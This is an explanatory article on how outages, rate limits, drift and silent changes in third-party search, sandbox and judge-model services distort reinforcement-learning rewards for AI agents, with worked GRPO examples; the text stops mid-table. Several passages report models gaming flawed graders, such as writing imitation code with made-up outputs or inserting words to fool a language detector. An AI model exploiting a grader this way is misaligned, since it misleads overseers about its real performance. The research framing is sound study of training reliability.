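# Failure attribution when a training signal depends on third-party services

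## What outside services do training runs and evaluations depend on?

Failure attribution means deciding what caused a bad result. When developers train an AI model, the bad result is usually a low score, and the cause is either the model or something it had to work with. If the model answers from memory and a fixed program on the developer's own machine checks the answer, little outside the model could have caused the low score. More can go wrong outside the model when it is an agent, meaning a language model that works in several steps and uses tools to search the web, read pages and run code. Other companies provide many of those tools and often the scoring as well.

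The training runs discussed here use reinforcement learning. A model attempts a task, something scores the attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. These scores are the training signal. An evaluation uses much the same setup but reports the scores without changing the weights.

Even a small project can make hundreds of thousands of outside calls. In *Reinforcement Learning with Decomposed Subtasks*, Terzolo, Sinha and colleagues (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter model to write research answers, using one machine with eight processors for about 23 hours. They report roughly 260,000 calls to Serper, which sells access to Google search results, and 50,000 to 100,000 calls to an OpenAI model that graded the answers.

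### One rollout from question to score

In an invented example, a research agent must find how much passenger numbers on a city's trams grew between 2019 and 2024. The task comes with a stored reference answer of 12.5 per cent.

The model being trained is called the policy, which means a rule for choosing the next output given everything that has happened so far. In *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems*, a survey by Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), the policy's actions include tool calls, and its observations are the pages, snippets and images that the tools return. A rollout is one complete attempt, from the question through all the tool calls and their results to the final answer. Rollouts can be long. In *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba's Tongyi DeepResearch Team allowed its agent up to 128 tool calls per task in evaluation.

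Our agent begins with a search. It sends the query over the internet through an API (application programming interface), which defines how one program sends requests to another, and receives either results or an error code. If the API is Serper's, this step depends on two outside parties, because Serper fetches the results from Google.

Next the agent opens the tram operator's annual report, a page the operator can change at any time. Most agents do not read the page as a browser shows it. Tongyi's agent uses Jina, another company's service, to turn the page into text, and a second language model then extracts what seems relevant to the agent's stated goal. The policy therefore receives a summary of the converted text, and the page, the conversion or the summary can go wrong. In our example nothing goes wrong, and the agent reads 48 million passengers for 2019 and 54 million for 2024.

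To work out the percentage, the agent writes a few lines of Python and runs them in a sandbox, an isolated environment where faulty code can't harm anything outside. A lab can build its own sandboxes or rent them. OpenAI rents out sandboxes, which it calls containers. According to its *Changelog*, it began billing eligible sessions by the minute in June 2026, with a five-minute minimum. If the code needs a library that the sandbox lacks, the sandbox downloads it from another outside party, a package registry, which is a public store of software such as PyPI for Python.

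The agent then writes its answer: passenger numbers grew by about an eighth, from 48 million to 54 million. A grader turns this answer into a score, which is the reward. A simple rule that looks for "12.5" would mark the answer wrong, so for free-form answers developers often use a judge model, a language model that compares the answer with the reference or with a list of criteria. Tongyi's reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Terzolo and colleagues use a weighted sum in which the judge's verdict on a list of criteria counts for 0.7 and a judged check of the citations can add another 0.06, so about three quarters of the highest possible reward comes from judge models. The training algorithm then compares the reward with those of other attempts at the same question and uses the comparison to adjust the model's weights.

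A developer can call a judge model by the name of a snapshot, which is one fixed version, or by an alias, which points to whatever version the provider currently serves. *DR Tulu* (2025), which describes the training of another open research agent, gives its judge as gpt-4.1-mini-2025-04-14, a snapshot with the date in its name. OpenAI's alias gpt-5.6 points to gpt-5.6-sol, and the company released or updated the model behind another alias, chat-latest, on four dates between May and August 2026. *Realtime floating tag does not point to the newest model*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes the company's 2023 explanation that most metrics improve with a new version but performance on some tasks may get worse, which is why customers can pin the old one. Terzolo and colleagues give their judge only as gpt-5.4-nano, without a date, so a reader cannot tell from the name whether one fixed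 version graded every rollout.

Snapshots are not permanent either. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page records a notice of 2 June 2026 that OpenAI would remove three image models from the API on 1 December 2026. Anyone who used a withdrawn model as a grader can keep the old scores but cannot produce new ones with it.

Some developers keep the live web out of training and use it only for evaluation. *Effective Reinforcement Learning for Agentic Search by Recycling Zero-Variance Queries During Training* (2026) describes an agent that searched a stored crawl of the web, ClueWeb22, during training. The researchers switched to live search through Serper for the evaluation to see whether the skill would carry over. Changes to the web could therefore affect the test results but not the training signal.

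### Four kinds of fault

An outage is a period in which a service returns errors or nothing. During the *DR Tulu* run, for example, the team accidentally ran out of Serper credits, and every Serper call returned an error for some number of training steps. Reward and answer length fell, while the number of tool calls rose because the model kept retrying. Serper itself was working normally, but an unpaid account and a broken server look much the same from inside a training run, and both leave error codes in the log.

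A rate limit is a cap on calls per unit of time, beyond which a service refuses or delays requests. Training runs hit these caps easily because they run many rollouts at once; *ModalSearcher* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists 768 parallel tasks in its configuration. The main *DR Tulu* run took 70 days, and more computing power would not have shortened it because API rate limits determined its speed. A refusal normally comes with error code 429, the standard web code for too many requests. A delay may produce no error code, only a slow reply or eventually a timeout on the caller's side.

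The HTTP status code does not always identify the cause of a failure. Since July 2026, OpenAI has let customers set a monthly spending cap, and requests beyond the cap return 429, the same code used for rate limits. A program that responds to every 429 by waiting a few seconds will recover from a rate limit, but its requests will keep failing if the cause is the spending cap.

Version drift is the gradual change in a service, package or website after someone builds a task that depends on it. Suppose the tram operator revises its 2024 figure from 54 million to 55.2 million (again an invented number), which raises growth to 15 per cent. An agent that reads the page and calculates growth correctly will get a 0, because the reference answer is still 12.5. The page loads normally, so there is no error code. Drift sometimes causes errors, for instance when a site deletes a page or a new version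 of a library breaks old code. *OpenWebRL* (2026), on training agents that operate a web browser, lists frequent layout changes, pop-ups, redirects and defences against automated visitors among the problems with live sites.

A silent change alters a service's behaviour without producing an error or a notice. For example, the judge's provider might adjust the model behind an unchanged name, after which the judge no longer accepts "about an eighth" as a match for 12.5 per cent. Providers' own publications are a poor source of examples, because a published change is no longer silent. In the closest case in OpenAI's changelog, an entry of 13 March 2026, the company reported fixing a small bug in how GPT-5.4 takes in images and added that quality might improve for some uses. The model's name stayed the same and callers received no error, so a team that missed the entry would have seen only that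 its scores on image tasks had changed.

Error codes are thus a rough guide to failures at best. Outages and refused requests usually produce an error code, drift seldom does, and silent changes never do. Even a service that has not changed can fail without an error. *SearchArt* (2026), another search agent, strips quotation marks from its queries because they often made the search API return an empty list. Since an empty list is a valid reply, the agent may conclude that the information does not exist.

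### What the model sees and how its work is scored

Each of these faults can affect either a tool result, which the model sees, or the grader. The table applies all four faults to the tram question.

| Fault | In a tool result | In the grader |
|---|---|---|
| Outage | The search API returns errors, and the agent guesses from memory | The judge model returns nothing, and the rollout gets no score or a default one |
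| Rate limit | Requests for the operator's page wait until they time out | Calls to the judge pile up, and some verdicts never arrive |
| Version drift | The operator's page shows a revised figure | The judge's alias now leads to a newer model |
| Silent change | The search engine starts to rank an unreliable page first | The judge stops accepting "about an eighth" |

A bad tool result changes the rollout itself. The policy reads the result and may then issue a different query or give a worse answer, and the transcript shows what it read. A grader fault changes only the score and leaves the transcript unchanged. The distinction is not always clear. With the revised passenger figure, the change comes in through a tool result, but the page and the agent's answer are both correct, and it is the grader's reference answer that is out of date.

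Yin and colleagues note that search tools may return different results from one run to the next, and they measured the variation in scores in two ways. They ran their agent five times on VisBrowse, a benchmark of visual web search, and had the judge, GPT-4o, score one fixed set of answers five times. Accuracy had a variance of 5.7 squared percentage points across the repeated runs and 0.35 across the repeated judgings, so randomness in the judge was a small part of the spread. The larger figure also includes the agent's own randomness, so it cannot be attributed to the search service alone. The smaller figure measures how consistent GPT-4o was over five passes, not whether its verdicts were right or would be the same a year later.

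### The attribution problem

Suppose the policy scores 0 on the tram question. The policy may be weak and have searched for the wrong thing. The search API may have failed, leaving even a competent policy with nothing to read. Or the judge may have changed and rejected an answer it would have accepted last month. Nobody can tell which of these happened from the score alone. The same is true of an average over thousands of rollouts. A reward curve may fall because the model is getting worse or because one of the services is getting worse.

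The Tongyi team ran into high latency, outright failures and inconsistent returns from external APIs. Its report says that the resulting contamination of the data "makes it nearly impossible to diagnose performance issues", because a poor outcome could come from a weakness in the policy or from the instability of the environment. The team adds in a footnote that limits on queries per second made its early ablation studies, which remove or alter one component of a method to see what difference it makes, less reliable. If the search service performs poorly during one arm of such a comparison, the researchers may discard a good idea or keep a useless one. The team later put a managed layer with caching, retries and backup sources between its agent and the outside services.

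Tracing a failure to its source is probably not "nearly impossible" for a run with good records. *OpenWebRL* records why each rollout ended, along with server delays and error traces, so that its developers can check whether a low reward reflects the model's behaviour or something external, such as a blocked site. Such records help identify most outages and some rate limits, because these leave a trace, but they are much less useful when a judge has become stricter without any error.

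Even with complete logs, attribution can be difficult because the policy and the service can both be at fault. Li and colleagues see it as an advantage of reinforcement learning that an agent can learn to recover when a query returns junk, a site blocks access or prices shift. On that view, a failed search is part of the task, and an agent that gives up after one error has shown a real weakness, even though it didn't cause the error. But skill doesn't help when every search fails for hours, so developers have to decide which failures count against the agent. Yin and colleagues' system ends the rollout after three consecutive rounds with errors and then assigns the cause. Malformed output or tool parameters count against the agent, and anything that stems from tool instability counts against the tool. This rule is workable, but it applies only after errors, so it would miss a page whose passenger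 figure had been revised.

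## What does a failed call do to the reward and the gradient?

A failed call harms a model through the weight update that follows it. Many training algorithms favour rollouts that score above the average for all attempts at the same task. If a failed call causes one rollout to be wrongly scored zero, that rollout looks worse than it was, and the lower average makes all the others look better.

### The group-relative advantage

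*OpenWebRL* and many other projects use an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). It gives each rollout a group-relative advantage:

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

Here r is the rollout's reward, and the mean and standard deviation are taken over all the rollouts in the group. The gradient is the direction in which the algorithm changes the weights. Each update makes the tokens of a rollout more likely if its advantage A is positive and less likely if A is negative. The effect is stronger the further A is from zero. In *OpenWebRL*'s multi-turn version, everything the policy wrote during a rollout gets the same advantage. If the last of 30 calls fails and the rollout scores zero, the update also makes the 29 good steps less likely.

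In an illustrative group of eight rollouts, four are correct. The mean reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so correct rollouts get an advantage of +1 and wrong ones get −1. If a brief outage of the judge model loses the verdicts on two of the correct rollouts, and the training code records zeros for them, the mean falls to 0.25 and the standard deviation to 0.43.

| Rollouts | Advantage without the outage | Advantage with the outage |
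|---|---|---|
| Two correct, verdict received | +1 | +1.73 |
| Two correct, verdict lost | +1 | −0.58 |
| Four wrong | −1 | −0.58 |

The update now discourages two correct rollouts as strongly as the wrong ones. The average advantage over all four correct rollouts is still +0.58, so the update still favors correct rollouts overall, but with a little over half its former strength. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) measures this kind of weakening before the division by the standard deviation, by summing "reward minus mean" over the correct rollouts. In the example, that sum falls from 2 to 1.

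The long-run effect of the two wrongly punished rollouts depends on what they have in common. If nothing distinguishes them from the other correct rollouts, such errors tend to cancel out over many groups. But if both searched the web and the other two answered from memory, the update makes searching less likely.

A longer outage can do less harm than a shorter one. If all eight verdicts are lost, every reward is zero and equals the mean, so every advantage is zero. (The standard deviation is zero too, so implementations add a small constant to the denominator.) Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies of grader errors, note that groups with identical rewards give no gradient and are common even when the grader works. The developer wastes the computing time but does not push the model the wrong way.

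This holds only if the rewards are identical. *OpenWebRL* gives a negative reward to rollouts that end in repeated format errors and zero to other failures. If that negative reward is −1 and one of eight rollouts receives it during a total judge outage, that rollout gets an advantage of −2.65 and the other seven get +0.38, so the update depends only on formatting. Rewards can also differ during a total search outage, because rollouts that never searched can still be right.

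### Random and selective faults

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero et al., 2026) calls a grading error random if its probability depends only on whether the answer was actually correct, and systematic if it also depends on the task or on what the model wrote. For systematic faults in outside services, "selective" may be a plainer word, since they affect some kinds of work more often than others.

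Two numbers describe a random fault. Let a be the false-positive rate, the probability that a wrong rollout gets a recorded reward of 1, and let b be the false-negative rate, the probability that a correct rollout gets a 0. Let R be the true reward, 1 or 0. A correct rollout records a 1 with probability 1 − b and a wrong one with probability a, so

expected recorded reward = (1 − b)R + a(1 − R) = a + (1 − a − b)R

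If a wrong answer is recorded as correct with probability a, and a correct answer is recorded as wrong with probability b, the expected recorded reward is a + (1 − a − b) times the true reward. Subtracting the group mean removes the constant a, which is the same for every rollout, and leaves the true difference between good and bad work multiplied by 1 − a − b. At a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, this factor is 0.7. If a + b = 1, the recorded reward contains no information about correctness, and if a + b is greater than 1, wrong answers get higher rewards on average. When the training code records a judge outage as zeros, a is 0 and b is the share of verdicts lost. As long as the losses are random, the outage weakens the signal but can't reverse it.

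Solving the equation for R gives a corrected reward:

R̂ = (r − a) / (1 − a − b)

With the same rates, a recorded 1 becomes 1.29 and a recorded 0 becomes −0.14. A correct rollout then averages 1 (0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14), and a wrong one averages 0. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) adapted this estimator from earlier work on mislabelled data. The estimator assumes that rewards are binary, that a + b is below 1, that the error rates are known, and that the chance of an error depends only on whether the rollout is correct.

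The rates a and b are hard to estimate even with a stable grader. El Mansouri and colleagues set aside a fifth of their training questions, about 1,500, to estimate them, and their bound still allowed an error of around 20 per cent in the factor 1 − a − b. Outages make estimation harder because their rate can change within the hour. Gupta and Joshi describe a variant that suits outages better because it needs only b, which developers can estimate during training by sending about a tenth of the rejected answers to a second grader.

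The correction also has no effect in ordinary GRPO. R̂ is a linear function of r, so subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives the same advantages as before. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore either omit the division or divide by an estimate of the true reward's standard deviation. Using an existing reward model as the grader, they trained a small Qwen model on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. It scored 76.5 per cent without correction, 79.1 per cent with the full correction, and 72.8 per cent with corrected rewards but the usual division. They read this as evidence that both parts of the correction are needed, but by their own algebra the last run should have matched the uncorrected one. The 3.7-point gap between those two is probably variation between runs, in which case the 2.6-point gain from the full correction could be too.

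### When failed searches score zero

Selective faults can change what the model learns to do. Suppose a policy answers 80 per cent of questions correctly when it searches and 60 per cent when it relies on memory. If a share d of searches fail because the service is down, and those rollouts score zero, the average reward for searching is 0.8 × (1 − d). This falls below the 0.6 for memory once d exceeds 25 per cent. At an outage rate of 30 per cent, the average reward for searching is 0.56, so the updates favour answering from memory, even though searching is much more accurate when the service works.

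The corrected reward doesn't help if it uses a single pair of error rates, because it rescales all rewards in the same way and 0.56 stays below 0.60. The developer would need a separate rate for rollouts that searched, so that dividing 0.56 by 0.7 recovers the true value of 0.8.

If users will face the same 30 per cent failure rate, and a failed search leaves them without an answer, the model is right to learn to answer from memory instead of searching. Learning this is a mistake when the outage happens only during training.

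The 25 per cent threshold also depends on the agent giving up after a failed search. If it instead falls back on memory and is right 60 per cent of the time, searching first earns an average reward of 0.8 − 0.2d, which stays above 0.6 unless every search fails. A policy that already recovers well from errors is therefore much less exposed than one that gives up. The threshold predicts only the direction in which many updates would push the policy, not how a model reacts within a rollout, such as the retries in the *DR Tulu* run.

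Once a model has stopped searching, it may take a long time to start again. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simplified model of GRPO in which the policy produces either good or bad answers. The balance between them shifts more slowly as either becomes rare, and an answer type whose probability has reached zero never comes back. The same should apply to searching. If an outage has cut the share of rollouts that search to 1 per cent, only about 8 per cent of groups of eight will contain at least one search, and the other groups provide no evidence that searching works again.

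The closest experimental parallel comes from Egashira and colleagues, who trained two models, Qwen and OLMo, to add and subtract decimals with a grader that rejected certain correct answers. One version rejected every correct answer written in English, so at first almost nothing earned a reward. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repetitive English words that caused the language detector to misclassify its answers. Another version rejected correct answers containing a common formatting mark, and the models stopped using the mark. So the policies dropped whatever coincided with lost rewards. They then learned the arithmetic, but later than with a reliable grader. Arithmetic doesn't require a formatting mark, though, while an agent that stops searching in the example above loses 20 points of accuracy.

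Egashira and colleagues add that if a grader rejects everything from one domain, the model gets no useful signal in that domain and its progress there can only level off. A website that blocks all of an agent's visits would have the same effect on every task that needs the site.

### Zero, retry, mask or resample

When a call fails during a rollout, the developer can score the rollout zero, retry the call, mask the rollout (leave it out of the update), or resample (run a new rollout in its place). To compare these options, suppose that each tool call independently has a 2 per cent chance of failing and that one failure ruins the rollout. A 20-call rollout then has a 67 per cent chance of surviving (0.98²⁰), and a 50-call rollout has a 36 per cent chance (0.98⁵⁰). Although calls fail at random, long rollouts are ruined more often because they make more calls.

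Suppose also that careful work with 50 calls gets the right answer 90 per cent of the time, that quick work with 20 calls gets it 60 per cent of the time, and that the policy attempts each equally often. All these numbers are illustrative.

| Response to a failed call | Recorded success, 50-call work | Recorded success, 20-call work | Share of 50-call work in the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score zero | 33% | 40% | 50% |
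| Retry once, then score zero | 88% | 60% | 50% |
| Mask | 90% | 60% | 35% |
| Resample | 90% | 60% | 35% |

Scoring a failed call as zero reverses the ranking, so the updates favour quick work. Rollouts cut off at the maximum length cause a similar problem. Rad and colleagues point out that their training library, VeRL, gives these rollouts a reward of zero, which adds systematic false negatives.

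Retrying works well here because the failures are independent, so two attempts in a row fail only 0.04 per cent of the time. In a real outage, the second attempt usually fails for the same reason as the first, and under a rate limit every retry adds to the load. *OpenWebRL* retries failed page loads, which makes sense for brief network faults. With a judge model, the developer should retry after an error but not after a low score, because giving rejected answers a second chance would raise the false-positive rate.

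Masking keeps the ranking right. It also solves the search problem, because the searches that remain still succeed 80 per cent of the time. But tasks that need 50 calls yield little more than half as many usable rollouts as tasks that need 20, so the model will improve more slowly at them. Masking also removes the penalty for failures that the policy caused itself. If the developer masks rollouts in which a malformed request led to an error, no update discourages malformed requests, and they may become more common as the updates take probability away from wrong answers. This is a good reason to count malformed output against the agent, as Yin and colleagues do. Gupta and Joshi studied a related case, rollouts cut off at the length limit, and report that masking them helped when the limit was short but not when it was long.

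Resampling brings the group back to eight usable rollouts, but it doesn't restore the mix, because the replacements face the same 2 per cent risk on each call. It also uses more compute, since a 50-call rollout needs 2.7 attempts on average to finish without a failure, against 1.5 for a 20-call rollout. During a full outage, the group never fills. If only the judge has failed, the transcript is complete, so the developer can save compute by storing it and grading it later, provided that the judge has not changed by then and the policy has not moved far from the version that wrote the transcript.

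Inverse-probability weighting is a standard statistical remedy for the imbalance that masking leaves. It weights each surviving rollout in the update in proportion to 1 divided by its chance of survival. A 20-call survivor gets a weight of 1.5 and a 50-call survivor gets 2.7, so short and long rollouts again count equally on average. The corrected reward is similar. When a = 0 it becomes r / (1 − b), which divides a recorded success by the chance that a success is recorded as one.

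The weights are correct only if the survival probabilities are. If the 2 per cent of calls that failed all fell in one complete outage lasting a fiftieth of the run, nearly 98 per cent of rollouts would survive whatever their length, and a weight of 2.7 for long ones would be far too high. Weighting also fails if survival depends on something the developer hasn't recorded, for example if hard questions lead to slow websites that time out. It can't help with tasks whose rollouts never survive, such as those on a blocked site, because there is nothing to weight. It also becomes erratic for very long rollouts. At 128 calls, the limit that Tongyi's agent had in evaluation, 7.5 per cent of rollouts survive and each survivor counts 13 times, so a few rollouts can dominate an update.

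### Experiments with noisy graders

Researchers have mostly studied these effects by taking a reliable grader and flipping some of its verdicts. This simulates a grader that makes mistakes fairly well, but it matches a search service outage less closely. Gupta and Joshi found no study that measured grading errors while training agents. Of the 46 training studies in their review, 44 used a Qwen model, mostly on maths.

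Rad and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 10,000 Python problems, with groups of eight rollouts and five runs per setting. They measured the share of new problems the model solved at the first attempt, which was about 12.8 per cent before training.

| False-positive rate (a) | False-negative rate (b) | 1 − a − b | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 20.8% |
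| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 13.4% |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The results follow the formula closely, including the collapse once a + b exceeds 1. The row with a = 0 and b = 0.7 corresponds to a judge outage that turns 70 per cent of passes into zeros at random. The model still improved in that case, by 3.2 points instead of 8. False positives at the same rate did more damage, so it is safer to score a missing verdict as a fail than as a pass.

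In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad and colleagues present a theory in which noise slows learning without changing where it ends, provided that a + b is below 1. The experiment stopped after 1,410 training steps, so it couldn't test the end point. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that noise lowers the final accuracy when training includes a fixed penalty for moving away from the original model (a KL penalty). Rad and colleagues' equations agree once they add such a penalty, so the two results conflict less than they seem to. More computing power may not recover the lost accuracy. In *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR*, small Qwen models were trained on GSM8K with noisy rewards, and the loss in accuracy persisted as the number of rollouts per question increased.

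The loss varies enormously between models, and the error rates alone don't predict it. With error rates of a = 0.3 and b = 0.4, El Mansouri and colleagues found that a Llama model with three billion parameters lost 0.2 points on a maths benchmark, while a Qwen model with four billion lost 27.

Several experiments found that noisy rewards did little harm. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model on simple Python problems and sometimes inverted the test results for an entire group of rollouts. With up to 20 per cent of groups inverted, the average score stayed within 1 point of the clean run, though the confidence interval at 20 per cent includes a loss of nearly 3 points. At 30 per cent, the score was about 2 points lower than the clean run. Inverting the results of individual rollouts did more harm. At a rate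 of 10 per cent, the final score was 86.3, compared with 88.3 when whole groups were inverted and 88.4 with no noise.

Their algebra helps explain the difference. Inverting a whole group exactly reverses its advantages. If this happens with probability p, the average advantage is (1 − 2p) times the true one, and the ranking within the group stays the same. An outage that zeroes whole groups does even less harm, because it erases advantages without reversing them. This suggests that a developer should send a group's grading calls together, so that they succeed or fail together. If 20 per cent of groups lose all their verdicts, the average advantage of correct work falls to 0.8 of its normal value. If 20 per cent of verdicts are lost individually, it falls to about 0.83 in the half-correct group of eight, but nearly one in five correct rollouts is pushed in the wrong direction.

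Other reports of tolerance need more caution. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) found that Qwen tolerated up to 70 per cent wrong labels in maths and science, but Llama got worse at 50 per cent, as did Qwen on graph problems. In *From Exploration to Exploitation* (2025), a Qwen model scored 81.4 per cent on GSM8K after training on correct labels and 80.4 per cent after training with 100 per cent label noise. If replacing all the labels lowers the score by only one point, the model probably wasn't learning much from them. One explanation, proposed in *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), is that Qwen had already seen some popular benchmark questions. On newly generated arithmetic problems, random or wrong rewards gave a Qwen maths model little or no stable improvement, while correct rewards helped a great deal. Researchers still disagree about the mechanism, but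 a score that barely changes under heavy noise is weak evidence that a training run can tolerate a faulty grader.

Errors that recur on the same question are worse than random ones. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, replaced correct reference answers with the model's own mistakes. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, this lowered the average score on five maths benchmarks by 1.5 points when 10 per cent of the answers were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were. A correction for noise failed even when it used the true error rates. Outdated reference answers, like the 12.5 per cent in the tram example, are recurring errors because the right answer is marked wrong every time the question comes up.

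The most destructive errors are false positives that the policy can trigger. Egashira and colleagues had their grader accept any answer containing a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the model began its answers with it but mostly kept calculating properly, and its accuracy levelled off at 64 per cent, compared with 86 per cent under a reliable grader. When the word was "python", the model wrote imitation code with made-up outputs, and its accuracy fell to 0.6 per cent. An outside service could allow the same kind of error if the training code counts a grader timeout as a pass. A policy that happened to write answers long enough to time out the grader would receive full reward for them, and the updates would make such answers more common.

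## What happens when agents are trained against live services?

*DeepTravel* (Ning, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained a travel-planning agent with real travel APIs, and also with a sandbox that held stored responses from those APIs. The agent improved with the stored responses but made no clear progress with the real APIs. This experiment changed how the agent's tools got their data, whereas experiments that flip a grader's verdicts leave the tools working normally.

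### Real travel APIs and stored responses

The agent plans trips for business customers of DiDi, a Chinese ride-hailing company. Its six tools search for flights, trains, hotels, places and web pages, and plan routes. Only the web search comes from another company, Bocha AI. The other five use DiDi's own travel and map interfaces, so the experiment is mostly about live services in general rather than third-party ones.

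When the agent makes a request that is new to the sandbox, the sandbox gets a response from the real API and saves it. Identical requests then receive the saved response, a practice known as replay. The sandbox refreshes its data every 24 hours.

With the real APIs, the success rate of tool calls was unstable and always lower than in the sandbox. The validation reward, measured on questions outside the training set, did not clearly improve. Ning and colleagues conclude that a stable sandbox is important for training. Their result supports this for their own system, but the sandbox removed several problems at once, and the experiment doesn't show which ones mattered.

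Besides rate limits, live services have changing prices and availability, which could lower the reward even if every call succeeded. The grader, a prompted DeepSeek-R1 model, gives a reward of 1 only if the itinerary is feasible and agrees with the tool responses at every turn. If a hotel's price changes between two searches in the same rollout, the itinerary can match only one of the two prices, and a strict grader would give it a zero.

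The sandbox also helps the agent learn from hard questions. If every rollout in a group fails, the training system saves the question and retries it later, ideally with the same tool responses. Those responses stay the same only until the data is refreshed. Training takes about 30 hours per 100 steps, so a question retried more than about 80 steps later will use new data.

To separate these causes, Ning and colleagues could have trained a third agent in a sandbox with fixed data and the same failure rate as the real APIs. Testing all the agents with the same tools would also help. If they validated each agent with the tools it had trained on, failed calls during validation would explain part of the gap in reward, regardless of what the agents had learned.

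The paper gives the sandbox's size as about one million stored items in its text but 117,844 in its table. Both figures are far larger than the 12,883 tool calls that the table lists for one pass through 500 training questions.

### Pacing and retries

Most teams that train search agents still use live services, with a layer of software in between to handle faults. The Tongyi team's layer, for example, combines caching, retries and backup sources with a cap on requests per second. The *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* overstates the effect when it says this gives the agent a "deterministic and stable interface", because each of these measures lets some changes in the services through or hides them.

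Pacing prevents refusals by making agents wait, which keeps the training run below the provider's rate limit. Suppose that 768 rollouts, the number of parallel tasks in Yin and colleagues' configuration, share an illustrative limit of 50 searches per second. Each agent can then search about once every 15 seconds, so 32 searches take at least 8 minutes. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) allow 32 tool calls per rollout in *WeAgent-MMSearch* but exclude from training any rollout that takes longer than 15 minutes. With a similar time limit, pacing would use over half the time available to rollouts that make 32 searches and might push some of them past the limit, even though the log would contain no refused requests.

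Retries let calls succeed despite brief faults, but they also hide how often the service fails. If 20 per cent of first attempts fail and four in five of those succeed on a retry, the agent sees failures on only 4 per cent of calls. A team that logs only the final result of each call could miss a long decline in the service, because the logged failure rate would change little until the retries began to fail too.

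### Caches

A cache stores responses so that the system can replay them. The four projects below differ mainly in how long they keep a response.

| Project | What the cache stores | How long a response lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues | Tool results | Within one group of rollouts on the same question |
| Ning and colleagues | Travel, map and web search responses | 24 hours |
| Liu and colleagues | Successful searches | Until a periodic refresh |
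| *SearchArt* | Search results and the text of web pages | Each page is fetched at most once |

Even a cache that lasts for only one group makes the comparison within that group fairer. In the tram example, suppose eight rollouts send the same query, and halfway through the search engine starts to rank an unreliable page first. The later rollouts may then get lower rewards just because they searched later. With a cache, all eight see the same results, so any difference in reward must come from something else. The results may still be different the next time the question comes up. Yin and colleagues say only that their cache improves the stability of web search "to some extent".

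A longer-lasting cache also protects against changes over weeks of training, but it can preserve mistakes. If the cache saved the tram operator's report before the operator revised its figures, the page will still match the reference answer of 12.5 per cent. If it saved the report after the revision, every agent that reads the page correctly will get a zero until the saved copy expires. Storing only successful searches, as Liu and colleagues do, doesn't solve this, because a search that returns outdated or irrelevant pages still counts as successful.

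*SearchArt* stores the text of each page but not the summary that the agent reads. A separate model writes a new summary on each visit, based on the agent's stated goal. This is sensible, since two rollouts may need different facts from the same page, but it means they can receive different tool results even when the page is cached.

Caching can also bias training towards familiar queries. SearchArt reuses a search result only if the new query is identical to the old one, and Liu and colleagues require a match after standardising the request. A familiar query is therefore answered from the cache, while a new one goes to the live service and may fail. Suppose, for illustration, that both kinds of query lead to a correct answer 80 per cent of the time when the search works, but that 10 per cent of live searches fail and leave the agent without a correct answer. Familiar queries then earn an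 average reward of 0.80 and new ones 0.72, so the updates favour familiar wording even though it is no better. None of the four projects reports whether its agent learned such a preference, but a team could check by comparing rewards for cached and live searches.

### Backup providers and simulations

When the main search service fails, Tongyi's layer can switch to a backup search API. This keeps the run going, but the backup may return different pages or rank them differently. Suppose the policy answers 80 per cent of questions correctly with the main engine and 70 per cent with the backup. If the backup handles 30 per cent of rollouts during a bad week, average accuracy falls by 3 points, even though every search succeeded and the policy did not change. If the switch happens partway through a group, some rollouts also get an easier task than others. *SearchArt* has a "disaster recovery"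 mechanism for the same kinds of problems, including slow replies, rate limits and temporary outages.

Training in a simulation avoids outside services. The Tongyi team built an offline environment from a 2024 copy of Wikipedia, with local search tools and questions written for it, and used it to test training methods cheaply before the final training on the real web. The simulated pages never change and no provider can refuse a request, so a fall in reward there must come from the team's own models or software. However, the simulation can't show how the agent handles pop-ups, blocked pages or conflicting sources.

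The *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* says that the reward curve in the simulation closely matched the one from the real environment, which suggests that the training algorithm works in both. This doesn't show that an agent trained only in the Wikipedia simulation would do well on the web, because each curve comes from training in a different environment. The report acknowledges a notable gap between simulation and reality, which is presumably why the team finished training on live services.

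### Error messages and discarded rollouts

Some failures get past all these protections, and many more come from the agent itself. Liu and colleagues' software corrects obvious mistakes, such as a slightly wrong tool name. If the agent's intention is unclear, the software returns a structured error message so the agent can correct the call. This saves rollouts that a small mistake would otherwise ruin. But the agent isn't penalized for the mistakes that the software corrects, so it may keep making them. Liu and colleagues use the same software in training and deployment, which limits the risk, but an agent that moved to another company's tools would lose this help.

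Their software also blocks a call that is identical to the one just before it, and returns an instruction to try something else. This breaks up pointless loops, but after a brief fault, repeating the same call is often the best response. An agent trained under this rule can't learn this unless the software exempts failed calls.

Yin and colleagues give a reward of 0 to rollouts that end because of an unstable tool, and 0.1 to those that end because of the agent's own repeated errors, such as malformed calls. Unless the training code also masks the rollouts with tool failures, an update on a group with one rollout of each type would favour the one with the agent's errors.

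Liu and colleagues instead mask rollouts that exceed the limits on time or total length, and compute the average reward from only the remaining rollouts so that the masked ones don't affect them. They tested the masking together with most of the recovery measures. The table compares the model before reinforcement learning with two versions trained afterwards.

| Model | Seven public benchmarks | The team's own benchmark | Average of all eight |
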